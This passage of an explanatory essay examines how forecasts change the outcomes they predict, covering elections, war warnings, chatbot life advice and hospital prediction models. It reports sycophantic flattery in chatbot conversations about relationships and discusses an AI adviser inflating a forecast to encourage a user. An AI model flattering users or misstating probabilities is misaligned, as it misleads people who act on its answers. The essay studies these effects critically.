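| Will this small company's share open higher tomorrow? | Strong, self-fulfilling | A few buyers can move the price |
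| Will the executive mention the merger? | Strong if the executive bets | One person controls the outcome |
| Will this trading strategy still be profitable next year? | Moderate to strong, self-defeating | Competitors copy it |
| Will this very large company's share open higher tomorrow? | Usually weak | The market is deep |
| Will this company's share price be higher in ten years? | Usually weak | Earnings matter more than an old forecast |
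| Will it rain on Saturday? | None | Trading affects only the contract's price |

An investor can often get a more reliable answer by asking about the business instead of its share price. A forecast of how many cars a manufacturer will sell next quarter may move its share price within minutes, but will probably have little effect on how many it sells.

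## Do forecasts change elections and wars?

Millions of people decide an election, while a few leaders can decide whether to start a war. An election forecast therefore needs a large audience to change the result, and even then its effects on different voters may cancel out. A war forecast might have a large effect if a defence minister reads it, even if it has none on a million other readers. For decades, researchers have used surveys, games and natural experiments to study how forecasts affect voters, but the evidence on wars consists almost entirely of individual cases.

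### How a forecast can change votes

Some voters move towards a party because it is ahead (the bandwagon effect), and others because it is behind (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, links the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. A forecast can also affect turnout, because people who think the race is already decided may not bother to vote.

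An election forecast can be self-fulfilling if it draws voters to the predicted winner, or self-defeating if it creates sympathy for the underdog. It can also have either effect through turnout, depending on whose supporters stay at home.

### Simon's argument that a published forecast can be correct

In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster who knows that a forecast will shift votes can still publish a correct one. He answered that the pollster can, by allowing for the shift in advance. According to Perdomo, Simon had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

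Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but a bandwagon effect adds 0.2 points to the candidate's share for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%. The correct forecast is 52.5%, because 52 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 52.5. With an underdog effect of the same size, the correct forecast is about 51.7%.

A correct forecast exists even if the underdog effect is strong enough to reverse the result. If a candidate who would otherwise get 52% loses two points for every point the forecast is above 50%, then after a forecast of 52% the candidate gets 48% and loses. But a forecast of about 50.7% comes true, and the candidate wins.

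A pollster who names only the winner, instead of forecasting a vote share, may have no correct prediction to make. If voters treat "she will win" as a forecast of 52% of the vote and "she will lose" as a forecast of 48%, the first announcement makes her lose and the second makes her win. A reader's comment on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* draws the same distinction between forecasting a number and naming a winner.

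John Barrow, who discussed Simon's proof in the book *Impossibility*, objected that Brouwer's fixed point theorem doesn't apply to discrete choices. Strictly speaking, this is right, because votes are whole numbers, but it matters little in a large election, where each vote changes the total only slightly. Some forecast will then be correct to within a few votes, unless a small change in the forecast changes many votes at once. That could happen if a minor candidate had promised to withdraw below a certain figure, but the result would then depend on one person's decision.

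Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the pollster must know how far people will believe a forecast to find the correct one. In Palacio-Vera's own model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and others do the same. If enough people do the opposite, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it, provided that a correct private forecast is possible. If almost everybody follows the crowd, the result depends on the forecaster's credibility. People in this model revise their expectations after each mistake, which voters can do as new polls come out, although the election itself happens only once.

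### A wrong forecast that comes true

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters. Ten other voters will each toss a coin to decide. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst wrongly concludes that Jones will win and announces this on television. Because of the announcement, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, raising Jones's chance of winning above 99.9%.

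A forecast that influences voters can make an analyst with a bad method look brilliant. Kopec uses an example with three voters to show how this complicates the testing of theories. The voters toss coins to choose between X and Y, and an analyst who thinks that voter A will choose X predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X is three times as likely to win if the analyst is right about A as if the analyst is wrong. If the announcement persuades voter B to back X, a win is only twice as likely, so the win is weaker evidence for the analyst's theory. Kopec also constructs one case in which a win counts against the theory and another in which it supports the theory more strongly than it would if nobody had heard the prediction. An AI forecaster's record in elections that it influenced could therefore be misleading in either direction.

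### Do voters follow the polls?

*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people were more likely to support a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls. The experiment found weaker evidence that people abandoned a party that was losing ground, and no evidence of an underdog effect. The pattern was the same for large and small parties.

Besco (2016) ran a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often told others how they would vote. An older experiment, *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), gave less support to the bandwagon theory. It found that in contests where voters knew little about the issues or parties, poll results alone did not make people switch, but more emotive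 messages did.

These experiments suggest that the bandwagon effect is more common than the underdog effect, but they mostly used polls rather than forecasts. A voter who sees a party rise in the polls learns that other people have come to like it, which may be a reason to take another look. A forecast that the party has an 80% chance of winning gives much less information about why it is likely to win.

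### Do win probabilities keep people at home?

A well-known formula for turnout holds that a person should vote if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost of voting. A confident forecast makes P seem smaller, so some people may decide that voting isn't worth the trouble.

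*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether win probabilities have this effect. In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans saw a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote, and others that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. Both figures described the same race, in which a small expected lead in vote share made victory very likely.

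| What people read | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the win probability expected a landslide. Nearly 9% of those who saw only win probabilities seem to have mistaken them for vote shares.

In the second study, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its probability of winning, both chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

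A player who cared only about money would have voted only when the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, which is rare in a group of any size. Many more players voted than would have under that rule, and they seem to have relied on a rough sense of whether their votes mattered.

### From lower turnout to a different winner

Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between leading and trailing teams. If a forecast keeps the same proportion of each candidate's supporters at home, the vote shares stay the same.

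A forecast's effect changes if one side is more exposed to it. Westwood and colleagues found that the American websites publishing win probabilities in 2016 had left-leaning audiences, and that the forecasts made people more certain of the result mainly when their own candidate was ahead. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate a 70% chance, and 3.4% of the voters who see it stay at home. If it reaches 20% of the candidate's supporters and 10% of the rival's (both invented figures), the candidate's vote share falls by almost 0.09 points. In a race as close as the one Gelman analysed in 2024, that would cut the chance of winning by about 2 points. Compared with a forecast of 50%, the slope is about −0.1, meaning that the chance of winning falls by about 0.1 points for each point added to the forecast.

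Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. That effect is large, but exit polls describe votes already cast elsewhere. Voters have the most reason to stay home when they are almost certain of the result, which is also when they can do the least to change it. In field experiments, phone calls telling people that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered. Postcards with the same message had no measurable effect, possibly because many recipients never read them.

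The forecaster Nate Silver argued on Twitter that the paper's survey found people underconfident and so contradicted its main claim. Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) reviews the dispute and finds no support for Silver's criticism. The table above does give it some support, since people who read "87%" put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. But the same people overestimated the vote share by almost 10 points. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both could be true, because people might treat a 75% chance as 65% and still imagine a landslide. If turnout depends on the imagined margin, the underconfidence doesn't refute the paper's theory.

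Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, raised a stronger objection. In a close race, win probabilities distort people's beliefs only slightly. In a lopsided race they distort beliefs more, but a huge number of people would have to stay at home to change the winner. Urminsky and Shen also pooled four studies with 854 participants and found no significant effect on people's intention to vote. The other side replied that saying you will vote takes no effort, and that 93% of the people in Westwood and colleagues' survey said they would, which left little room for a forecast to raise or lower the figure. The voting game charged players to vote to avoid this problem, but paying a dollar in an online game is not much like waiting an hour in a queue.

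Gelman doubts that an influence as small as a forecast has large effects on behaviour, but notes that a small effect could decide a close election, and concludes, "I just don't know." Westwood and colleagues likewise acknowledge in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that their work can't establish whether forecasts decided the 2016 presidential election.

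In a later study, *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website that forecast the 2022 US elections for state governor and showed its forecasts to 1,327 people in 15 states. The forecasts heightened people's emotions and slightly increased their intention to take part in the elections, the opposite of the effect in the voting game. The size of the effect depended on the design of the chart. The researchers didn't measure whether anybody voted, so both results could be correct. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 63% of 134 voters who had used forecasting websites thought the forecasts affected other people's voting decisions, though few thought their own had changed.

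The evidence supports a small effect of forecasts on elections, but the direction is uncertain. A forecast would change the winner only if a few thousand votes could decide the race and the forecast mainly reached one side.

### AI and the 2026 midterms

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published a month before the US midterm elections, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In the Pew survey mentioned earlier, 8% used chatbots for election information. The AP-NORC figure may be higher partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* estimates that 15% of voters would seek information from chatbots, and that these voters were disproportionately young, Black, Hispanic or Asian. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of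 1,000 adults in April, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

These figures measure AI's reach as a source of political information, not how many people asked a chatbot who would win. That information could change an election without forecasting anything. A chatbot may persuade a voter by giving reasons to prefer one candidate, or keep someone from voting by giving the wrong closing time for a polling station. Either could matter more than a forecast, but neither is feedback in the sense used here, because the chatbot's answer isn't about the result it changes.

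A chatbot can combine a forecast with advice in a single conversation. Suppose a voter asks whether it is worth queuing for two hours, and the chatbot replies that the voter's candidate has a 95% chance of winning, so there is no need. The forecast depends on most of the candidate's supporters voting, but the advice encourages them not to. If the chatbot gives thousands of supporters the same advice, it undermines its own forecast.

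No published experiment appears to have tested how AI forecasts affect turnout or vote choice in a real election. The studies of voters used polls or statistical models, and people may trust a chatbot more or less than either.

### How a warning can change a war

A forecast that one country will attack another may deter the attack. The threatened country may move troops to the border, call on allies or publicly reveal the plan, and the attacker may then decide that the war would do it more harm than good. But the attacker may instead interpret the troop movements as preparation for an attack on itself and strike first. International-relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma. Even if the warning doesn't prevent the attack, it may save lives by giving people time to leave or stock up on food.

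Suppose a defence minister asks an AI adviser whether a neighbour will attack this year. Raising the forecast from 0% to 100% makes the minister 60 percentage points more likely to send troops to the border. If the troops deter the neighbour, they cut the chance of an attack by 30 points, so the slope is 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.18. If they provoke the neighbour, they raise the chance by 20 points, so the slope is +0.12.

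An adviser who gives deterrence a 60% chance and provocation a 40% chance would calculate an average slope of −0.06. (All these numbers are invented.) That looks about as harmless as a typical election forecast because two large effects partly cancel out in the average. The real neighbour will react in only one of the two ways, so the actual effect will be large.

Simon's argument is also less secure here, because the response to a forecast may depend on one minister with a sharp threshold for mobilising the army. In that case, as in the Covid example, there may be no correct forecast.

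The best-known recent case of a public warning came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From late 2021, the US government repeatedly warned that Russia might invade, and released intelligence to support the warnings. They did not deter Russia, which invaded on 24 February 2022, but they may have helped Ukraine's allies agree on sanctions in advance. In January 2022, before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy.

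We cannot tell from this case how much public warnings usually change the chance of war, because nobody knows what Russia would have done if the United States had kept its intelligence secret. Governments are also more likely to publish a warning when they already think the danger is high, so a simple comparison of crises with and without public warnings would make warnings look more dangerous than they are.

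### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a government receives 20 warnings, each putting the chance of an attack at 70%. If it ignores them all, about 14 attacks will follow. If it responds to every warning and deters half of the attacks, seven will take place. Critics will then notice that no attack followed 13 of the 20 warnings.

Suppose a second adviser exaggerates. It also issues 20 warnings that put the chance of attack at 70%, but the real chance is only 35% each time and the government's response has no effect. Seven attacks occur again. The two advisers have identical records, although the first prevented seven wars and the second prevented none. Both get a Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

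An adviser can make its forecasts more accurate by allowing for the government's response, but this may make its warnings less useful. If the chance of attack falls linearly as the first adviser's forecast p rises, the response function could be f(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p. A forecast of about 47% is then correct, because the chance of attack after it is also 47%. A forecast of 70% would be wrong, but it would cut that chance to 35%. Training the adviser on the accuracy of its live warnings would push it towards the 47% forecast, which leaves the country in more danger.

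*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a similar dilemma for climate scientists. If their public forecasts assume that governments will respond, people may lose the sense of urgency that makes governments respond. The essay suggests this is one reason scientists often sound more alarmed in the media than in their papers.

Apparent false alarms can also weaken the response to later warnings. In May 1973, Israel mobilised some of its forces after signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. In October, Egyptian forces massed again. Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until the final hours, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The May alarm may have made the October signs easier to dismiss, though Israeli intelligence had other reasons for its mistake. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt had intended to attack in May, so it is unclear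 whether that alarm was false.

Conflict early-warning systems have the same problem. ViEWS, for example, run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, forecasts deaths from political violence in the coming months. Researchers usually judge such systems by comparing the forecasts with the deaths that followed. If peacekeepers read a forecast and prevented a massacre, the forecast would be counted as an error. No published evaluation appears to measure how often this happens.

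Bettors can also put pressure on the record of what happened. One of those who threatened Emanuel Fabian over the missile report said it would cost them $900,000, and according to Techdirt, another offered a journalist a share of the winnings for getting the story changed. This is a single case, and it affected the reporting of a war, not its course. But if such a campaign succeeded, forecasters would be scored against a false outcome.

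### The same question from a student and a minister

Questions about the acts of a few leaders ranked fifth among the seven question types, but a particular question about war can rank much higher or lower, depending on its audience. The table shows one question, "Will country B attack country A this year?", with only the audience changed.

| Who reads the answer | What they might do | Likely feedback |
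|---|---|---|
| A student in a distant country | Write an essay | None, like an eclipse |
| The public in country A | Stock up, leave or press the government to act | Usually weak for the attack itself, stronger for the number of deaths |
| Country A's defence minister | Move troops or call on allies | Strong; self-defeating if this deters B, self-fulfilling if it provokes B |
| Country B's leader | Order the attack or call it off | Potentially very strong, because the leader makes the decision |

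These ratings come from reasoning about each reader's options, because no measurements are available. Governments seldom disclose which forecasts their leaders have read, and there appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI forecast changed a decision to go to war. An experiment could test how officials respond to AI warnings in a war game, but it couldn't show how a real enemy would react.

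The audience can also change without the adviser's knowledge. A student might post the answer online, a newspaper might report it, and an official in country A might then read it. By then the forecast has lost its context, including any caveats the adviser gave the student.

Unlike most readers, country B's leader is reading a forecast of their own decision. The leader might take a high probability to mean that the attack is already inevitable, or that everyone expects it and country A will be ready. For the leader, this is the same kind of question that people ask about their own plans.

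## What happens when people ask about their own choices?

When a student asks a chatbot "Will I finish this degree?", the student both reads the forecast and makes many of the decisions that determine the outcome. Reach is 1, so the strength of the feedback depends on how much the answer changes the student's plans and how much those plans affect the outcome.

People's plans matter more for some questions than for others. Someone who asks "Will I go running tomorrow?" controls almost all of the outcome. Finishing a degree also takes money, good health and passing marks. The answer to "Will this relationship last?" depends partly on a partner, who may never see what the adviser said.

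### Forecasts, recommendations and predictions for professionals

A student who asks "Will I finish?" is asking for a forecast, which events will eventually prove right or wrong. If the student asks "Should I carry on?", the answer is a recommendation, which events can't prove true or false in the same way, although a good one depends on forecasts, such as the student's chance of passing and the degree's effect on their income.

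Users can easily confuse a prediction with advice. A student who hears "you have a 20% chance of finishing" may treat it as advice to leave, and one who hears "you should leave" may conclude that the chance of finishing is low.

When a college, rather than the student, asks "Will this student finish?" and a tutor reads the answer, the student may never learn about the forecast, in which case they can't dispute it or try to prove it wrong. The forecast's effect depends on whether the tutor offers the student extra help or gives up on them.

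### Who asks, and what they ask for

About 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with the chatbot Claude sought personal guidance, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 27% of these conversations were about health, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships.

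*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes users who want help with their own thinking from users who want the AI to supply the judgement. A user who asks "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" still makes the choice, while one who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" leaves it to the AI. In two public collections of conversations, users who wanted to choose an action left the choice to the AI a little under half the time. Users who wanted an interpretation or a judgement, a category that includes predictions, left it to the AI more than 90% of the time.

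The researchers also analysed about 141,000 messages donated by 52 American chatbot users. For a given person, the odds that a personal request left the judgement to the chatbot rose by about 40% a year. Such requests didn't rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less help with personal writing. The donors had all used chatbots regularly for personal matters, so they may not be typical. They underestimated how often they left judgements to the chatbot, and many disliked what they learned.

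Relationship questions carry an extra risk because the AI usually hears only one side. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Earlier work cited by Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. A user who describes only their partner's faults could therefore get a gloomy forecast, make less effort and find that the forecast was right. Researchers can reduce the sycophancy, sometimes with a simple instruction, and Stanford University (2026) reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

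### How often people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

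These figures don't show how much the advice changed behaviour. Some people would have done the same things anyway, and the control group's chatbot also made suggestions. The trial had no group that faced the same problems without AI. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

People didn't become much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following advice that the researchers' grading system rated as high-stakes. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which fits the earlier argument that a forecast has the most influence when it differs from what its reader expected. The researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so something else may explain the link.

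The advice did little to improve people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined scale. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

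Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A Google DeepMind experiment found the opposite at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first conversation, people who used either of two personalised versions reported taking less of the chatbot's advice than people who used an ordinary version, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. One personalised version was designed to use memories of earlier conversations but had none yet, so its instructions may have caused the difference. Uptake rose in every group over the following days.

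After the five days, people who had used the ordinary or the memory-based version felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have changed without one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which patients with access to a chatbot were less inclined to follow medical advice, although their doctors found them easier to communicate with. Advice from an AI can therefore replace advice from someone else, which helps or harms the patient depending on which advice was better.

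These studies show that people are willing to act on what a chatbot tells them. But none of them randomly varied an AI's forecast of a person's own success, so they don't measure how much an AI's answer to "Will I finish this degree?" affects whether the person finishes.

### How the question itself changes behaviour

Asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it before anyone gives them an answer. In one experiment, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect.

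*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. The average effect of asking was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for missing studies. If half of a group would have acted anyway, a standard conversion implies that about 61% would act after being asked, using the larger figure, or 57% using the smaller one. Questions that asked people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29. The effect was smaller for difficult behaviours and after longer delays, and there was no reliable effect on risky behaviour.

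Even these figures may be too high. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out in a commentary that Wood and colleagues included studies that did not assign people at random. Their review of 33 randomised comparisons on health behaviour found an effect size of 0.09, which would raise a 50% rate to about 54%. The only trial in that review with a plan registered in advance found no effect. Two large later trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, also found no effect.

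In these studies, a researcher asked people about a subject they might not have been thinking about. Someone who asks a chatbot about dropping out has probably thought about it already, so asking may have little further effect. Any effect of asking is separate from the feedback, because it would be the same whatever the chatbot answered.

### When a medical forecast improves its own record

A forecast given to a professional can do harm and still score well on the usual measures. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer patients. It uses old records to build a model that predicts from tumour growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. The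 hospital then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts, because they seem to have the most time to benefit.

Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get worse forecasts and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy was helping these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The hospital now gives it only to patients who don't benefit.

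The table gives invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of survival | 70% | 50% |
| Survivors when everyone has radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Survivors when only patients with slow-growing tumours have it | 70 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the extra deaths all occur among the patients with the worse forecast. The average Brier score stays at 0.23 because a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies.

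A calibration check would reveal the change, because only 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast now survive. But suppose the hospital then retrains the model on its latest records. The new model forecasts 30% for these patients, the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy, and 30% of them survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated and its Brier score has improved to 0.21, but the patients are no better off.

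Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast, to predict a yes-or-no outcome.
- Before the model arrives, either everyone gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, only patients whose forecast is above a threshold get it.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

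Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of survival, the predicted outcome in this example. The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that treatment helps, or gives it to a group that treatment hurts. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on the old records. In the researchers' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The proof doesn't cover real hospitals, which use more features and already treat patients differently from one another.

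A model's AUC can fall because doctors used the model to help patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that kept only models whose AUC rose would keep the radiotherapy policy and abandon the drug.

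### What is wrong with a true prophecy?

People usually give a forecaster credit when a forecast comes true. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a forecast that makes itself true hides mistakes and makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, apart from any harm in the outcome.

Most of these prophecies begin with a "process mistake", which means treating something as fixed when your own actions influence it. The hospital makes this mistake if it regards six-month survival as a fact about the tumour alone, when survival also depends on the radiotherapy. If someone later asks who caused the extra deaths, the model's builders can say they only made predictions, and the doctors can say they only relied on those predictions.

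A self-fulfilling forecast removes the surprise that eventually prompts people to look for the cause of an ordinary mistake. King and Mertens imagine a software fault that makes a police force's predictions of crime "hotspots" random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions appear to work. Another captain changes which officers visit those places but not how many. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, so she discovers something is wrong.

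The first captain may then trust the software more, and its developers may train the next version on her figures. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a student that they will probably fail, and the student stops studying and fails, they may trust it more next time. The student can't tell whether the forecast contributed to the failure, because they might have failed anyway and can't take the same degree again after a more hopeful forecast.

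A personal forecast can also come true without changing events. If a chatbot predicts that someone will be unhappy in a relationship, they may start to notice more irritations and judge the relationship more harshly, even though their partner behaves as before. King and Mertens distinguish this influence on how people measure or interpret an outcome from influence on the outcome itself.

Understanding the feedback doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, doctors use a test to predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome, so they withdraw life support and the patient dies. Everyone may know that the prediction leads to the death, and the decision may still be right. But if doctors withdraw life support after every such prediction, they never find out which patients would have recovered, so the deaths aren't evidence that the test is reliable.

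This is a strong objection to using a record of true forecasts as proof of quality, but a less convincing reason to prefer forecasts that fail. King and Mertens think that failed forecasts usually alert people to mistakes, but in the heart-attack example, the AUC was worse because the treatment worked.

### Can encouragement be honest?

In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson randomly chose about a fifth of the pupils at an American school and told their teachers that a test had shown these pupils were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other pupils'. Psychologists have argued about the size of this effect ever since, but it suggests that a baseless forecast can sometimes help the person it describes.

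The case for deliberate encouragement rests on the premise that an adviser can't avoid having some influence. If a discouraged student asks whether they will finish, a gloomy answer, a hopeful answer and a refusal to answer may all affect what they do next. If the student wants to finish, it seems reasonable to prefer an answer that helps, as teachers and coaches regularly do.

King and Mertens point out that someone who deliberately makes a prophecy fulfil itself relies on other people not understanding what is going on, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did with the teachers. Once everybody knows that a forecast exists only to bring about its outcome, it has become part of a plan and is no longer really a prediction.

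This argument rules out only some encouragement. The student on the evening course had a 50% chance of finishing but expected only 30%, and the slope was 0.27, so the correct forecast was about 57%, which is already encouraging. The adviser could explain exactly how it reached that figure, including the part that comes from the student's reaction, and the student would still have good reason to feel more hopeful.

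If the adviser said 90% instead, the student's chance of finishing would rise by nine points to about 66%, but the student would overestimate that chance by 24 points. They might turn down a job or borrow money as a result. The extra encouragement would probably disappear if the adviser explained where the 90% came from, and a student who discovered the exaggeration would have less reason to trust the next forecast.

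An adviser can often encourage people without changing the forecast. It can suggest a study timetable or point out that the student has already passed the hardest module. If this raises the chance of finishing, the adviser can then truthfully give a higher forecast.

### When several answers would be correct

Honesty is harder to define when more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose another student will keep studying in the evenings only if they believe they have at least an even chance of finishing. They have an 80% chance if they keep studying and a 30% chance if they stop. A forecast of 80% would be correct because it would keep them studying, and a forecast of 30% would also be correct because it would make them stop. A forecast of 55%, halfway between the two, would be wrong because it would keep them studying and so raise their chance to 80%.

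As with the bank that had three correct forecasts, accuracy can't settle which forecast to give. Either number alone would be true but would leave out the most useful fact, that the result depends on whether the student keeps studying in the evenings. A more honest answer gives both: "About 80% if you keep studying in the evenings, and about 30% if you stop." The student can then decide what to do instead of waiting to see what happens. These two conditional forecasts can have feedback of their own.

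If the adviser can give only one number, it could choose the one that best serves the user's stated goal and explain that the other was possible. This is fairly easy to defend for a student who wants to finish. It is much harder to defend when someone asks whether their relationship will last and either 20% or 70% would be correct. The user may be asking because they don't know whether they want it to last. If their partner is abusive, the higher forecast could help keep them in the relationship.

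The choice of forecast also matters more when one company makes it for everyone. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions that influence events create new responsibilities for developers, deployers and regulators. If one chatbot always chose the most hopeful correct forecast and another always chose the gloomiest, both could be perfectly calibrated, but more of the first chatbot's users would stay in their degrees and relationships.

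## Does asking "what if" remove the feedback?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome for each action or event that might precede it, as in "80% if you keep studying in the evenings, and 30% if you stop". Instead of asking "Will cases rise?", a health ministry can ask how likely a rise is with and without social distancing. Similarly, climate scientists forecast global temperatures separately for several levels of future air pollution.

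### Two forecasts where no single one is correct

In the Covid-19 example from the first section, officials order distancing only if the forecast is above 50%, and distancing always works, so any single forecast turns out wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that a pair of forecasts solves the problem: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Officials compare the two figures and order distancing, and few people fall ill. If they had not ordered it, many people would have fallen ill, as the pair also predicted. The pair still influences the officials' decision, but it is correct whichever decision they make.

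Events can test only one of the two forecasts. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every action that people might take after reading it, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the actions they certainly won't take. The 100% figure in the example falls under the second definition, because officials who read both forecasts always order distancing.

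Some Covid forecasters limited the feedback more simply. They kept the plain question but forecast only a short way ahead, because they expected new health measures to have little effect on the numbers so soon.

### Which conditions block the feedback?

An outcome is forecast-invariant, given a condition, if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome's chance once the condition is known. In symbols,

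P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the condition and do(F) means that somebody has issued the forecast F. The slope is then zero within each branch, such as "with distancing".

Boeken and colleagues represent each situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that the diagram alone guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path stays open, the diagram also fits a response like the officials' threshold, for which no forecast is correct. If the response is continuous, a correct forecast still exists, but to find it the forecaster has to account for the feedback.

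In the Covid example, the forecast affects the outcome only through the distancing order. A forecast of a bank run can also affect the outcome through depositors. Suppose a newspaper asks how likely a run is if the central bank lends to a troubled bank, and how likely it is if the central bank refuses. Depositors read the answer too, and a high figure may frighten them into withdrawing their money whatever the central bank does. If the chance of a run without the loan is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast for that case, the slope in that branch is still 0.5, and the correct forecast is still 40%.

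Morale can have the same effect. A student who hears "80% if you keep studying" may go into the exam more confident than one who hears "60% if you keep studying", even if they study equally hard.

The newspaper could keep the forecast from depending on the panic it might cause by asking how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money this week, and how likely if they withdraw a third. But readers would then have to guess how much depositors will withdraw, which was a large part of what they wanted to know.

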